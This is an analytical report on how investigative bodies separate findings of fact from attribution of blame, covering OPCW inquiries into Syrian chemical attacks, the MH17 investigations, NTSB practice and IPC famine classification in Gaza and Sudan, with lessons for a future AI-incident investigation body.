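In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", whoever was involved in attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. It examined nine incidents in its first year or so and blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas. Western governments proposed sanctions in response, which Russia and China vetoed in February 2017.

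Five weeks later, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in the north-west. The Fact-Finding Mission sent an advance team within 24 hours but could not visit the town for security reasons, according to the Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression's *OPCW Fact-Finding Mission Confirms Use of Chemical Weapons in Khan Shaykhun* (2017). In June the mission confirmed that sarin had been used, without naming a perpetrator. On 26 October the joint mechanism announced that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible. Its evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched an ingredient from the stockpile Syria had handed over for destruction.

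The investigation had gaps. The joint mechanism's investigators never reached Khan Shaykhun either, and hospital records showed 57 patients arriving before the attack. The investigators reported this discrepancy but did not determine whether it came from staging or from bad record-keeping in an emergency. Russia emphasized both points, but it had already vetoed the mechanism's renewal two days before the report came out, arguing that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed renewal twice more after the report was released.

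| Date | Voting body | Proposal | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2015 | Security Council | Create the joint mechanism | 15 to 0 | Adopted |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew it for a year | 11 to 2, 2 abstaining | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew it for a year | 11 to 2, 2 abstaining | Russian veto |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12 to 2, 1 abstaining | Russian veto |
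| 10 April 2018 | Security Council | Create a replacement | 12 to 2, 1 abstaining | Russian veto |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW member states | Let the OPCW identify perpetrators | 82 to 24 | Adopted |

Russia could end the joint mechanism without refuting its findings, because the mandate had an expiry date and any permanent member could block an extension.

The OPCW's members have no veto. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, though they hardly ever needed to vote on matters of substance in the organisation's first twenty years, according to *Syria, Russia and the politics of chemical weapons*, an article on the Arab politics website Al-Bab. The June 2018 vote led to the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work a year later. The team could take up only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use and that the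 joint mechanism had not resolved.

### Douma: whether anyone used a chemical weapon

One of the attacks that went through both stages took place on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a besieged town near Damascus that government forces were about to recapture. Videos showed dozens of bodies in an apartment block. Rebels blamed the government, while Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, had staged the scene.

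Syria itself asked for the Fact-Finding Mission on the same day the OPCW offered to send it, and Russia welcomed the request. The inspectors entered the country on 14 April. The United States, Britain and France had already decided that President Bashar al-Assad was responsible, and they bombed Syrian military sites that same day.

The inspectors took another week to reach Douma. Gunmen attacked a UN security team that was assessing the first two sites, and residents had buried the dead by the inspectors' first visit on 21 April. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019), the inspectors collected 129 samples, of which laboratories tested 44, and interviewed 39 witnesses. The inspectors examined no bodies. Syrian officials accompanied them on site and declined to open some locked apartments.

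Chlorine gas soon breaks down, so the laboratories looked for compounds it leaves behind. Two wood samples contained bornyl chloride, which forms when hydrogen chloride reacts with a substance common in pine. Chlorine produces hydrogen chloride as it decomposes, but so do the poison gases phosgene and cyanogen chloride. All the wood samples contained trichlorophenol, which neither of those gases should produce. Household bleach could have produced it, but the inspectors saw no bleach stains. In one apartment they found corrosion on lamps, pipes and drawer handles. The laboratories found no trace of nerve agents.

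The inspectors also examined two yellow gas cylinders, each about 1.4 metres long. One lay on the roof terrace of the building where most of the bodies had been filmed, with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. The other lay on a bed in a second building. Three outside experts, working separately, used calculations to analyse the damage and found it consistent with the cylinders having hit the roofs. The mission considered whether a shell had made the hole in the terrace, but thought this unlikely because the blast would have left fragments.

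In March 2019 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, as a weapon. Without samples from the dead, it could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical.

### A finding that pointed to a culprit

The mission had not said who was responsible, but Al-Bab (2019) pointed out that if the cylinders fell from the air, government forces or their allies must have dropped them, because the rebels had no aircraft.

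Russia therefore disputed the mission's physics, arguing that its simulations implied a drop from under 200 metres, whereas Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns. It said a cylinder dropped from 2,000 metres would hit the roof at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage. The OPCW (2019) replied in writing that the mission had assumed nothing about aircraft or altitude, which were outside its mandate. Russia's impact speed is roughly that of an object falling 2,000 metres in a vacuum. Air resistance would have slowed a real cylinder, but the mission did not point this out because it would not discuss the height of the drop.

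The limit did more damage when the disagreement came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee who had helped the mission collect information in Douma. He concluded that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", according to SABC News. In *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019), Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said the mission's report had left out the assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", so he had told Henderson to submit it to the identification team. He added that the mission had weighed the information in it, and that all three outside experts had reached the opposite view.

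Arias's explanation fitted the mandate but was hard to defend as science. Al-Bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019) notes that it might seem odd that the mission could discuss cylinders falling from the air but not cylinders placed by hand. These were the two main explanations for the same evidence, and an investigator can't properly test one without the other. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* goes further, accusing the mission of considering no competing explanation and of merging the witnesses' testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies. The first charge is fair about manual placement but overstated, since the mission did consider an explosion.

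An AI investigation could easily have trouble separating what happened from who did it. Suppose a body is allowed to establish how an attack on a power grid happened but not to say who was responsible. If the logs show that one company's model wrote the attack code, the investigators identify the developer just by describing what happened. If they leave the model out to stay within their mandate, they can't adequately explain the attack.

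Later leaks concerned the chemistry. Bellingcat (2020), an investigative website, posted a June 2018 draft of the mission's interim report, and WikiLeaks published notes of a meeting that month at which toxicologists doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. A second inspector had protested that managers were rewriting the interim report in a misleading way. These complaints were more serious than Henderson's because they were about whether a chemical attack had happened at all.

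An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. Arias dismissed the men's conclusions as wrong and uninformed. He pointed out that Henderson had never been part of the mission, and that the second man had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis. But the inquiry had investigated the leaks, not the science, so it gave doubters little reason to change their minds.

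### Douma: who did it

The identification team gave a better answer in a report that the OPCW (2023) published almost five years after the attack. The team tested four scenarios: that someone had brought chemical weapons to the site and used them there, dropped them from the air, launched or spread them in some other way, or staged the attack after a conventional bombardment. For each scenario, it also asked whether a chain of command or a rogue unit had been responsible. It split the staging theory into separate claims, such as that rebels had brought in bodies, placed cylinders over existing holes or contaminated the rooms with bleach.

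The team had much more to work with than the mission. It reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It added a third chemical laboratory, a toxicologist who had never worked on the case, and experts on trajectories and terminal velocity. They simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions ran drop trials with real cylinders.

The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. The cylinder on the roof terrace released chlorine in very high concentrations and killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The other cylinder only partially ruptured. The team also investigated suggestions by Syria and Russia that the attack had been staged,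 but found no concrete information to support them.

Limited access weakened the team's investigation. Syria refused its coordinator a visa, never let the team visit the site, and in July 2021 reported that the two cylinders it had been storing as evidence had been destroyed. Russia maintained that OPCW members had no legal power to make the 2018 decision. A determined sceptic can also object that the OPCW was checking its own work. The team's use of new experts and a new laboratory partly answers this objection, and the team finally tested the explanation that the mission's mandate had excluded. On the published evidence, a helicopter attack is a much better explanation.

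The team described its findings as factual and left legal responsibility to others. It had no authority to assign criminal guilt or to make a final finding that Syria had broken the convention. OPCW member states decided on the political consequences. The team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, which included the use of nerve gas. In April 2021, member states voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstaining, for the mild penalty of suspending Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

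### What the courts have done

No court appears to have tried anyone for the Douma attack of 2018. The most advanced case seems to be one in France about the attacks of August 2013, which also hit Douma. A French-Syrian woman and a human rights group filed a complaint in 2021, and her nationality gave French prosecutors jurisdiction, according to the Associated Press' *A former Assad aide detained in France over 2013 chemical attack* (2026). UN inspectors had established in 2013 that the weapon was sarin, but to identify a defendant, a French police unit had to reconstruct the Syrian military chain of command, according to Infobae's *Francia imputó al ex general sirio Bassam al-Hassan* (2026).

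In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals. An appeals court upheld Assad's warrant in June 2024, but France's highest court annulled it in July 2025. The International Commission of Jurists' *One step forward and one step back in the pursuit of justice* (2025) explains that the court based its decision on Assad's immunity as president when the warrant was issued, not on the strength of the evidence. Kasprzak (2025) reported for AFP that the presiding judge said magistrates could issue a new warrant because rebels had since overthrown Assad. Magistrates signed one that month, although Assad had fled to Russia.

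On the day it annulled the warrant, the court also ruled in a separate case that lower-ranking officials have no immunity for international crimes, according to FIDH (2025), a human rights federation that was a party to the proceedings. That ruling may matter more in practice than the annulment. In December 2026 Lebanon extradited Bassam al-Hassan, a general who had been the link between Assad's office and the centre that developed chemical weapons. France charged him with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes, according to The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026). By then, thirteen years had passed since the use of sarin was confirmed. We will learn how much weight judges give the inspectors' work only if there is a trial.

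### What the division gained and cost

The clearest benefit of separating the two questions was access to the site. Syria invited the mission, which could not assign blame, but refused to admit the identification team, which could. Without the mission's visits in April 2018, the identification team would have had no samples from the site to re-examine. The separation also narrowed the disagreement slightly. Russia told the OPCW in 2019 that it did not dispute that chlorine might be present on the cylinders, only how the cylinders had got there. But it still denied that anyone had used a chemical weapon, so there was no agreement even on the question the mission was allowed to answer.

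The main drawback of dividing the work was delay. The finding on use took nearly eleven months and the finding on responsibility almost four more years, although the second team had other attacks to investigate and did not start on Douma until January 2021. In the meantime, the cylinders disappeared and witnesses faced threats. Some of this delay was avoidable. Dividing the work does not require the second body to wait for the first to finish, and the mission could have tested every physical explanation while leaving someone else to identify the perpetrator.

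The Security Council veto is harder to design around, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and both countries hold one. If an AI attribution body needed the Council to renew its mandate, either government could block the renewal to protect one of its own companies. A body created by majority vote, like the identification team, would survive, but the government or developer under suspicion might refuse to cooperate. The identification team could work around a refusal because other inspectors had already collected samples and outside experts could run tests by dropping cylinders onto concrete. AI investigators would have no substitute for a developer's internal logs, so the legal power to obtain them would need to be in place before an incident.

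## Flight MH17: a safety board, a criminal court and international bodies on one event

Air-accident investigators avoid the question of blame on principle, whereas the first inspectors in Syria avoided it because Syria and Russia would not have accepted anything else. The investigators' rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the treaty, first adopted them in 1951. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. A safety board, a team of prosecutors, a criminal court and two international bodies have since examined what happened.

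### Causes without blame

The sole objective of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). Governments must keep the investigation separate from any proceedings that do apportion blame. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads, though it can hand the investigation to another country. The country that built the aircraft takes part, and a country that lost many citizens may send an expert (Uniting Aviation, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*).

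In the United States, this work falls to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. It determines the "probable cause" of every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, but it cannot force anyone to make them. Its recommendations can still lead to quick action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The investigation took about a year.

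A no-fault investigation can still make it obvious who made a mistake. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB found that four critical bolts had been missing when the airline received the aircraft, which clearly pointed to the manufacturer. But the board did not decide whether Boeing had broken the law or owed the passengers money.

Congress has barred courts from admitting as evidence, in a damages suit about an accident, any part of the NTSB's own report on it, including the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause. Lawyers can still offer investigators' factual records, such as measurements of the wreckage, under the ordinary rules of evidence, and the board publishes most of these records. Investigators can also testify about facts they found, usually in a deposition before the trial, but not about their opinion of the cause. A family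 suing a manufacturer can therefore show the jury a photograph of a cracked part, but not the board's conclusion that the crack brought down the plane.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB is too small to employ experts on every aircraft, so it lets companies join an investigation as "parties" if their products or staff were involved. Parties help examine the wreckage and can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. The board does not admit lawyers, insurers or victims' relatives as parties, so the people likely to sue these companies have to wait for the public file to see evidence the companies helped collect.

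The best-known complaint about this system concerns TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. In 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the central tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. Boeing had studied heating of that tank in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but investigators did not receive the study until 1999. Boeing said its civilian engineers had not known about it. Even if that is true, the investigators lost time on a question that Boeing had already studied.

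A 1999 RAND study of the NTSB warned that parties to an investigation have a conflict of interest when they expect lawsuits, and recommended that the board use more outside experts. The board has some power over parties that break its rules. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company gave reporters unpublished details. A board investigating an AI model would need the developer's engineers at least as much as the NTSB needs a manufacturer's, so bills that copy the NTSB for AI have the same problem.

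### Five bodies, one missile

MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when it broke up over the Donetsk region, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 283 passengers and 15 crew died, and 196 of the dead were Dutch.

| Body | Question | Standard | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Safety Board | What destroyed the aircraft, and why was it flying there? | No legal standard | October 2015 | A Buk missile; Ukraine had reason to close the airspace |
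| Joint Investigation Team | Who was responsible? | Enough evidence to prosecute | 2016 to 2023 | Launcher came from a Russian army brigade; four suspects |
| District Court of The Hague | Were the four defendants guilty? | Legally and conclusively proven | November 2022 | Three convicted, one acquitted |
| ICAO Council | Did Russia break the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft? | Claim well founded in fact and law | May 2025 | Yes; Russia has appealed |
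| European Court of Human Rights | Did Russia violate human rights? | Beyond reasonable doubt | July 2025 | Yes |

Ukraine could have led the safety investigation but handed it to the Netherlands within a week. The Dutch Safety Board's investigators could not reach the crash site until November because of the fighting. They started with flight recorders, photographs and radar data, and later rebuilt the front of the aircraft from recovered wreckage. Metal fragments, some shaped like bow ties, matched a warhead used on Buk missiles, which are Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missiles. Cockpit microphones had recorded a sound wave that placed the explosion just outside the cockpit, above and to the left. The board calculated that the missile came from somewhere within an area of about 320 square kilometres. It did not try to find the exact launch site because that was outside its mandate.

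The Joint Investigation Team, of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, took up that question. It used intercepted phone calls, witnesses, and photographs and videos of a Buk launcher on the road. The team showed that the launcher crossed from Russia into Ukraine, reached the field and returned to Russia after the crash, according to NL Times. It traced the missile to a Russian army unit based in Kursk, DutchNews.nl (2025) reports. In 2023 the team said it had found strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the weapon, but not enough evidence for further prosecutions. It never publicly identified the crew that fired the missile.

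The criminal court tried four men for helping to deploy the launcher, without knowing who had fired the missile. None attended, and only Oleg Pulatov sent lawyers to contest the evidence. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* places the launch in a farm field near Pervomaiskyi. Dutch judges may convict only if there is enough admissible evidence and it convinces them. The court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted Pulatov because the evidence did not show that he had contributed. Russia has not extradited any of the convicted men.

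A criminal court cannot convict a state, but the judges found that Russia controlled the separatists' self-declared republic at the time, according to The Insider's *Flight MH17 shot down by Buk launcher from “DPR”-controlled territory*. Australia and the Netherlands had already taken Russia to the ICAO Council, a body of 36 governments that can settle disputes under the Chicago Convention. On 12 May 2025 the council found, by what the UK Government's *MH17* (2025) calls a "clear majority", that Russia had broken the convention. This was the first time the council had decided the merits of such a dispute.

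Two months later the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible. According to the court statement quoted by Dhaka Stream, the judges concluded that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The launcher could not tell the two apart when operating alone, and Russia had taken no measures to identify the target accurately. The judges did not need to decide who had fired, because Russia was responsible for both its own forces and the separatists. The court's *Q&A* (2025) adds that Russia had obstructed the investigation and disclosed "inaccurate and fabricated information".

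The European Court applied proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet its judgment convicts nobody, because it decides only whether a state violated human rights.

### How much the agreement proves

All five bodies agree that a Buk missile destroyed the aircraft, and the four that looked beyond the physical cause also agree that Russia was involved. But they did not reach these conclusions independently. The European Court of Human Rights took the facts of the crash from the Joint Investigation Team and the Hague court, and added evidence about the relatives' suffering. The Hague court relied largely on the team's file. The Dutch Safety Board did separate physical work, so there were in effect two investigations, both led by the Netherlands.

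Russia calls the Netherlands and Ukraine interested parties, in a statement quoted by Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*. Both were, since the Netherlands lost 196 citizens and Ukraine was at war with the people it accused. That is a good reason to check their evidence, and the Hague court did. Pulatov's lawyers challenged the case against him, and the judges considered alternative scenarios and acquitted him. Malaysia, Australia and Belgium also had investigators on the investigation team.

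The safety board's findings may have narrowed the disagreement. Days after the crash, Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been near the airliner. By 2015 Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk, accepted that one of its missiles had destroyed the plane, but claimed that it was fired from near Zaroshchenske, which Russia said Ukrainian forces held. The Russian foreign ministry still blames a Ukrainian Buk in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, citing markings that it says link the missile to Ukraine. The Hague court had already examined and rejected the Zaroshchenske theory.

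### Russia's appeal

Russia took part in the early stages of the European case but stopped in 2022. It left the ICAO proceedings in June 2024, rejecting the council's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). The Kremlin called the European judgment void. But Russia is contesting the ICAO decision at the ICJ, where it filed an appeal on 18 September 2025 and its written argument on 29 June 2026.

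Russia's objections cover "jurisdiction, applicable law, factual findings and fatal procedural violations", as quoted by AP (2025). One objection is that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). Article 89 of the convention preserves countries' freedom of action "in case of war". *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?* (Pezzano, 2026) considers whether a state that started the aggression can rely on that article. Russia's argument is also hard to reconcile with its denial that it shot down the plane.

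Russia's complaint about the council itself is stronger. According to TASS, the foreign ministry objects that the council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. This is true, and it is a weakness in a body that rules on legal responsibility. The appeal to the ICJ partly makes up for this weakness, because judges will now review the decision.

The council had told Russia to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands, but the convention suspends such decisions during an appeal. In November 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said the decision was frozen and the case had reached the merits, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Australia and the Netherlands must still answer in writing before the court holds hearings.

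The ICJ has already ruled on one claim about MH17 without deciding who was responsible. In a separate case, Ukraine argued that the launcher given to the separatists was a "fund" and that Russia had therefore financed terrorism, as *The MH17 Judgment and Its Legal Implications* explains. In January 2024 the judges rejected the claim because weapons were not "funds" under the treaty, so the ruling did not clear Russia of shooting down the plane.

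### Fifteen months or eight years

The Dutch Safety Board reported 15 months after the crash. The Hague court ruled after eight years and four months, and the two international findings took almost eleven years. The board was faster mainly because it only had to explain what had happened to the aircraft. Its investigators could work out most of that from the wreckage and the recorders, even though they reached the crash site late. The board did not have to find a suspect, show who controlled a militia or give anyone a chance to defend themselves.

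Prosecutors had to do all of this, and politics also delayed them. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council proposal for an international tribunal. The five countries on the team did not choose the Dutch courts until 2017, and the trial began in March 2020. Still, the team named the launch field in 2016 and the Russian brigade in 2018, so the public had a fairly specific attribution long before the verdict.

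The international bodies also look slower than they were, because their cases began years after the crash. The Netherlands applied to the European Court in 2020, and that case took five years. The ICAO case began in March 2022 and took just over three. Both could have started sooner, but then they would have had less of the criminal investigation to rely on. After an AI disaster, a government that wanted a quick finding on state or corporate responsibility would also have to choose between filing early and waiting for better evidence.

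### Does barring blame make witnesses candid?

A mechanic who forgot a check may admit it to someone who wants to prevent the next crash, but not to someone who could take away his licence. To encourage such admissions, Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings. Authorities may disclose them only if they decide that the benefit of doing so outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations.

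The best evidence that protection works comes from the reporting of smaller mistakes. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report errors confidentially and without punishment. They filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. The new law also made reporting compulsory, which accounts for some of the increase, though few people would comply if reporting their own errors led to punishment. But the controllers were worried about their own jobs, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit will hand over an embarrassing study.

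English judges have given some support to both sides of the argument. In 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed a British accident report as evidence in a damages claim over a passenger's death in a vintage plane, despite warnings that this would discourage witnesses. Two years later the High Court refused to give police the pilot's statements to investigators about a crash at the Shoreham air show that killed 11 people. It thought disclosure would deter future witnesses from speaking openly. Both courts were predicting how witnesses would behave, and there seems to be no good study of whether admitting reports in court makes investigations worse.

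The English rulings are at least right to protect witnesses' statements, because a witness cares much more about who will read his own words than about who will read the board's conclusion. The American rule does nearly the reverse. It keeps the board's conclusion out of court, while the NTSB publishes many of the interviews. If candour depended mainly on secrecy, American witnesses would have strong reason to say little. The NTSB still adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, though that number does not show how much the witnesses held back.

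TWA 800 is a more direct warning that barring blame is no substitute for the power to demand a company's records. The ban on using NTSB reports in court already protected Boeing, yet investigators waited three years for the company's study. With MH17, no promise of a blame-free inquiry persuaded the launcher's crew to come forward. The safety board succeeded without a confession because it had metal fragments and sound recordings.

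When the law bars a court from considering a safety board's conclusion, a victim's family has to hire experts to prove the cause again, often against a manufacturer that helped to examine the wreckage. Dutch law contains a similar bar, so the MH17 prosecutors could not simply present the safety board's report as proof and commissioned their own forensic work. The relatives had to wait longer but spent little, because the state paid for the investigation and the criminal court could also consider their claims. The court ordered the convicted men to pay them more than €16 million. After a crash with no prosecution, a family would have to pay for the forensic work itself.

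Even a full set of legal findings does not guarantee payment. *Dutch government's MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Dutch government had spent more than €220 million on the disaster and was still trying to recover it from Russia. When the European Court ruled in July 2025, more than 500 relatives were still waiting for it to consider their own applications.

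For most accident victims, the English approach is probably better than the American one, because it gives them the report without exposing everything a witness said. But manufacturers who know a judge will read the report have more reason to dispute every sentence of the draft.

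## Technical committees that apply numerical scales: famine and cyber attacks

Famine analysts measure how bad conditions are in an area and compare the results with fixed thresholds, a narrower job than that of air-accident investigators, who explain a single event. The analysts use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments run together. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre grades cyber attacks in a similar way. Both groups can rate how severe a disaster is without deciding who is responsible for it.

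### Three thresholds and a second opinion

The IPC ranks food insecurity in five phases, of which famine is the worst. According to a fact sheet from the IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it meets three conditions:

- At least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

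In a population of 500,000, the third threshold means 100 deaths a day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month. A city of that size could lose 2,000 people to hunger in a month without being in famine. A law with a fixed threshold of 100 deaths would classify the same hunger as a catastrophe by the second day. The death rate also leaves out people killed by bombs or bullets, so analysts have to judge why people died as well as count the deaths.

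A team of analysts from the partner organisations makes the first classification by consensus. If the analysts find famine or cannot agree, the IPC's support unit convenes the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts who took no part in the analysis. The committee examines the raw data and decides whether a famine classification is plausible. The IPC classifies famines but leaves it to governments and international agencies to declare them, though few people outside the system make this distinction.

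Wars that cause famines also stop people from measuring them, so the IPC has a rule for missing data. Analysts who have clear evidence on all three measures can classify "famine with solid evidence". If they have clear evidence that an area has passed two thresholds, and reasonably judge that it has probably passed the third, they can classify "famine with reasonable evidence". The IPC used to call the second category "famine likely", and FEWS NET (2024), a famine warning network funded by the US government, still used that name in an explainer. The old name probably gave the public a better idea of the remaining doubt.

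### Gaza, August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded, with reasonable evidence, that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It was the committee's fifth review of Gaza since December 2023 and the first to find a famine. The committee went further than the analysts, who had finished their work on 4 August. They had rated food insecurity in the governorate as "at least" phase 4 and could not reach a conclusion on deaths.

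| Measure | Threshold | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme lack of food | 20% of households | 36% in a July telephone survey | A second survey gave a much lower figure |
| Child malnutrition | 15%, by arm measurement | Over 15% by the end of July | No representative survey |
| Deaths from hunger | 2 per 10,000 a day | About six reported a day across the Gaza Strip | No survey of the relevant weeks |

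Reuters (2025) reported on 27 August that Israel had demanded that the IPC retract the finding. Two weeks later, Israel's foreign ministry and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that oversees aid to Gaza, published *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), which sets out Israel's objections, some much better than others.

The food figure came from interviews with 504 households in the governorate. A second survey covered 350 households there, and Israel says this survey found only 12 percent in the worst category, which is below the threshold. In its annex, the committee rated the two surveys equally reliable but preferred the first because it used more indicators, which tended to agree with each other, and because the same provider had been collecting data since 2023. Those are decent reasons, but the committee should have explained such an important choice in the main text. It did recommend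 checking whether different organisations had translated the hunger questions into Arabic in the same way.

The 30 percent malnutrition threshold applies to children's weight for their height. Nobody had been able to conduct a representative survey in Gaza, so the committee used upper-arm measurements that aid workers had taken of children at clinics and during vaccination and feeding programmes. The IPC's threshold for arm measurements is 15 percent. Critics accused the IPC of quietly lowering its standard, but it had accepted arm measurements since 2019 and had used them to find famine in South Sudan and Sudan. The IPC said much the same in a statement quoted by The Jewish Chronicle. Alex de Waal, a famine expert who heads the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that Israel "won't permit humanitarian data collection and then complains about the quality of the data".

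A better objection is that a malnutrition rate of 15 percent measured by arm circumference might not be equivalent to 30 percent measured by weight. The committee accepted that an arm measurement figure above 15 percent could mean either phase 4 or famine. To choose between them, it relied partly on a 2019 study of surveys in the Middle East, in which malnutrition by weight was 1.9 times as common as malnutrition by arm circumference. Dividing 30 by 1.9 gives about 16 percent, close to the IPC's threshold. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calculated a ratio of about 1.3 from the same data, which would raise the threshold to 23 percent.

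They also pointed out that the published July data on more than 15,700 children gave a rate of 12.2 percent. They said the IPC replied on 30 August that the committee had used a larger dataset, received on 12 August, that did not appear in its annex. Israel described the new dataset as "bordering on outright fraud". Omitting a table is much less serious than fraud and does not prove it. But if Israel's account of the reply is right, outsiders could not check the committee's most important chart when the report came out.

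Even the direction of the error is uncertain. The committee thought the measurements understated malnutrition because many of the children were already receiving food supplements. Israel thought they overstated it because clinics attract sick children. Only a representative survey could show which effect was larger.

### The deaths nobody had counted

The evidence on deaths was the weakest. Gaza Governorate had about 45 percent of the Strip's 2.1 million people, so the famine threshold there would be roughly 190 deaths a day. Gaza's health ministry was reporting about six hunger deaths a day for the whole Strip. If the committee was right, the ministry was missing about 97 percent of the deaths that count towards the threshold.

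The committee argued that officials were not recording many deaths at home, and that doctors were listing injuries as the cause of death when malnutrition had prevented a patient from recovering. The famine threshold also includes deaths from diseases that malnutrition made fatal, most of which the ministry's hunger figures would leave out. Earlier surveys had found about twice as many deaths as the ministry, which supported the claim that officials were undercounting. But those surveys ended before the summer and found a death rate of about one per 10,000 a day, half the famine threshold, even with violent deaths included. The committee therefore inferred the death rate from the rapid rise in malnutrition and the collapse of health care.

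The IPC's rule allows such an inference, and many more people would have died before a proper count was available. That seems a good reason to accept weaker evidence when deciding whether to send food. The committee's language was harder to justify. It rated the food security evidence as "medium" in an annex, but told governments in the report that there should be "no equivocation, no doubt". A certifier who expects courts to use its findings would do better to repeat the evidence rating in the headline.

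The committee made no famine classification for the neighbouring governorate of North Gaza. It thought conditions there were similar or worse, but the telephone survey had reached only 94 households and there was too little evidence on malnutrition. An AI developer could similarly avoid a finding of catastrophic harm by withholding its logs, if investigators could draw no conclusions where data were missing. A rule written in advance, stating what investigators may infer when a particular record is missing, would reduce the benefit of withholding it.

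Israel also accused some committee members of political bias and threatened to give the IPC's donors "evidence" of misconduct, according to an AFP report carried by Dawn. The IPC did not retract its August finding. After a ceasefire in October 2025 let in more food, it reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine. That month the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) backed efforts to improve data collection in Gaza. Yet Action Against Hunger's *What is famine* lists the Palestinian territories among the current famines of 2026. People tend to forget that a famine finding, like the one in August, covers specific dates.

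### Sudan's objection

A year earlier, in July 2024, the committee had concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Darfur, Sudan, where fighting between the army and the Rapid Support Forces had cut off aid. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had estimated in January that 2.5 people per 10,000 were dying there each day. In March and April it screened more than 46,000 children and found 30 percent of them acutely malnourished. These figures were months old when the committee met, and the fighting made new surveys extremely difficult. The committee suspected that there was also famine in neighbouring camps but did not yet have enough evidence to conclude this.

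Sudan's army-led government denied that there was a famine. Its agriculture minister had already argued that 755,000 people in the worst category were too few to count as a famine in a country of about 50 million. His arithmetic was roughly right, since the World Peace Foundation (2024) puts that number at 1.6 percent of the population. But the IPC classifies areas, and one camp can be in famine while most of the country is not. The choice of area can therefore decide the result, and for an AI harm, so can the way incidents are counted. A certifier should fix the area or the unit of counting before looking at the numbers.

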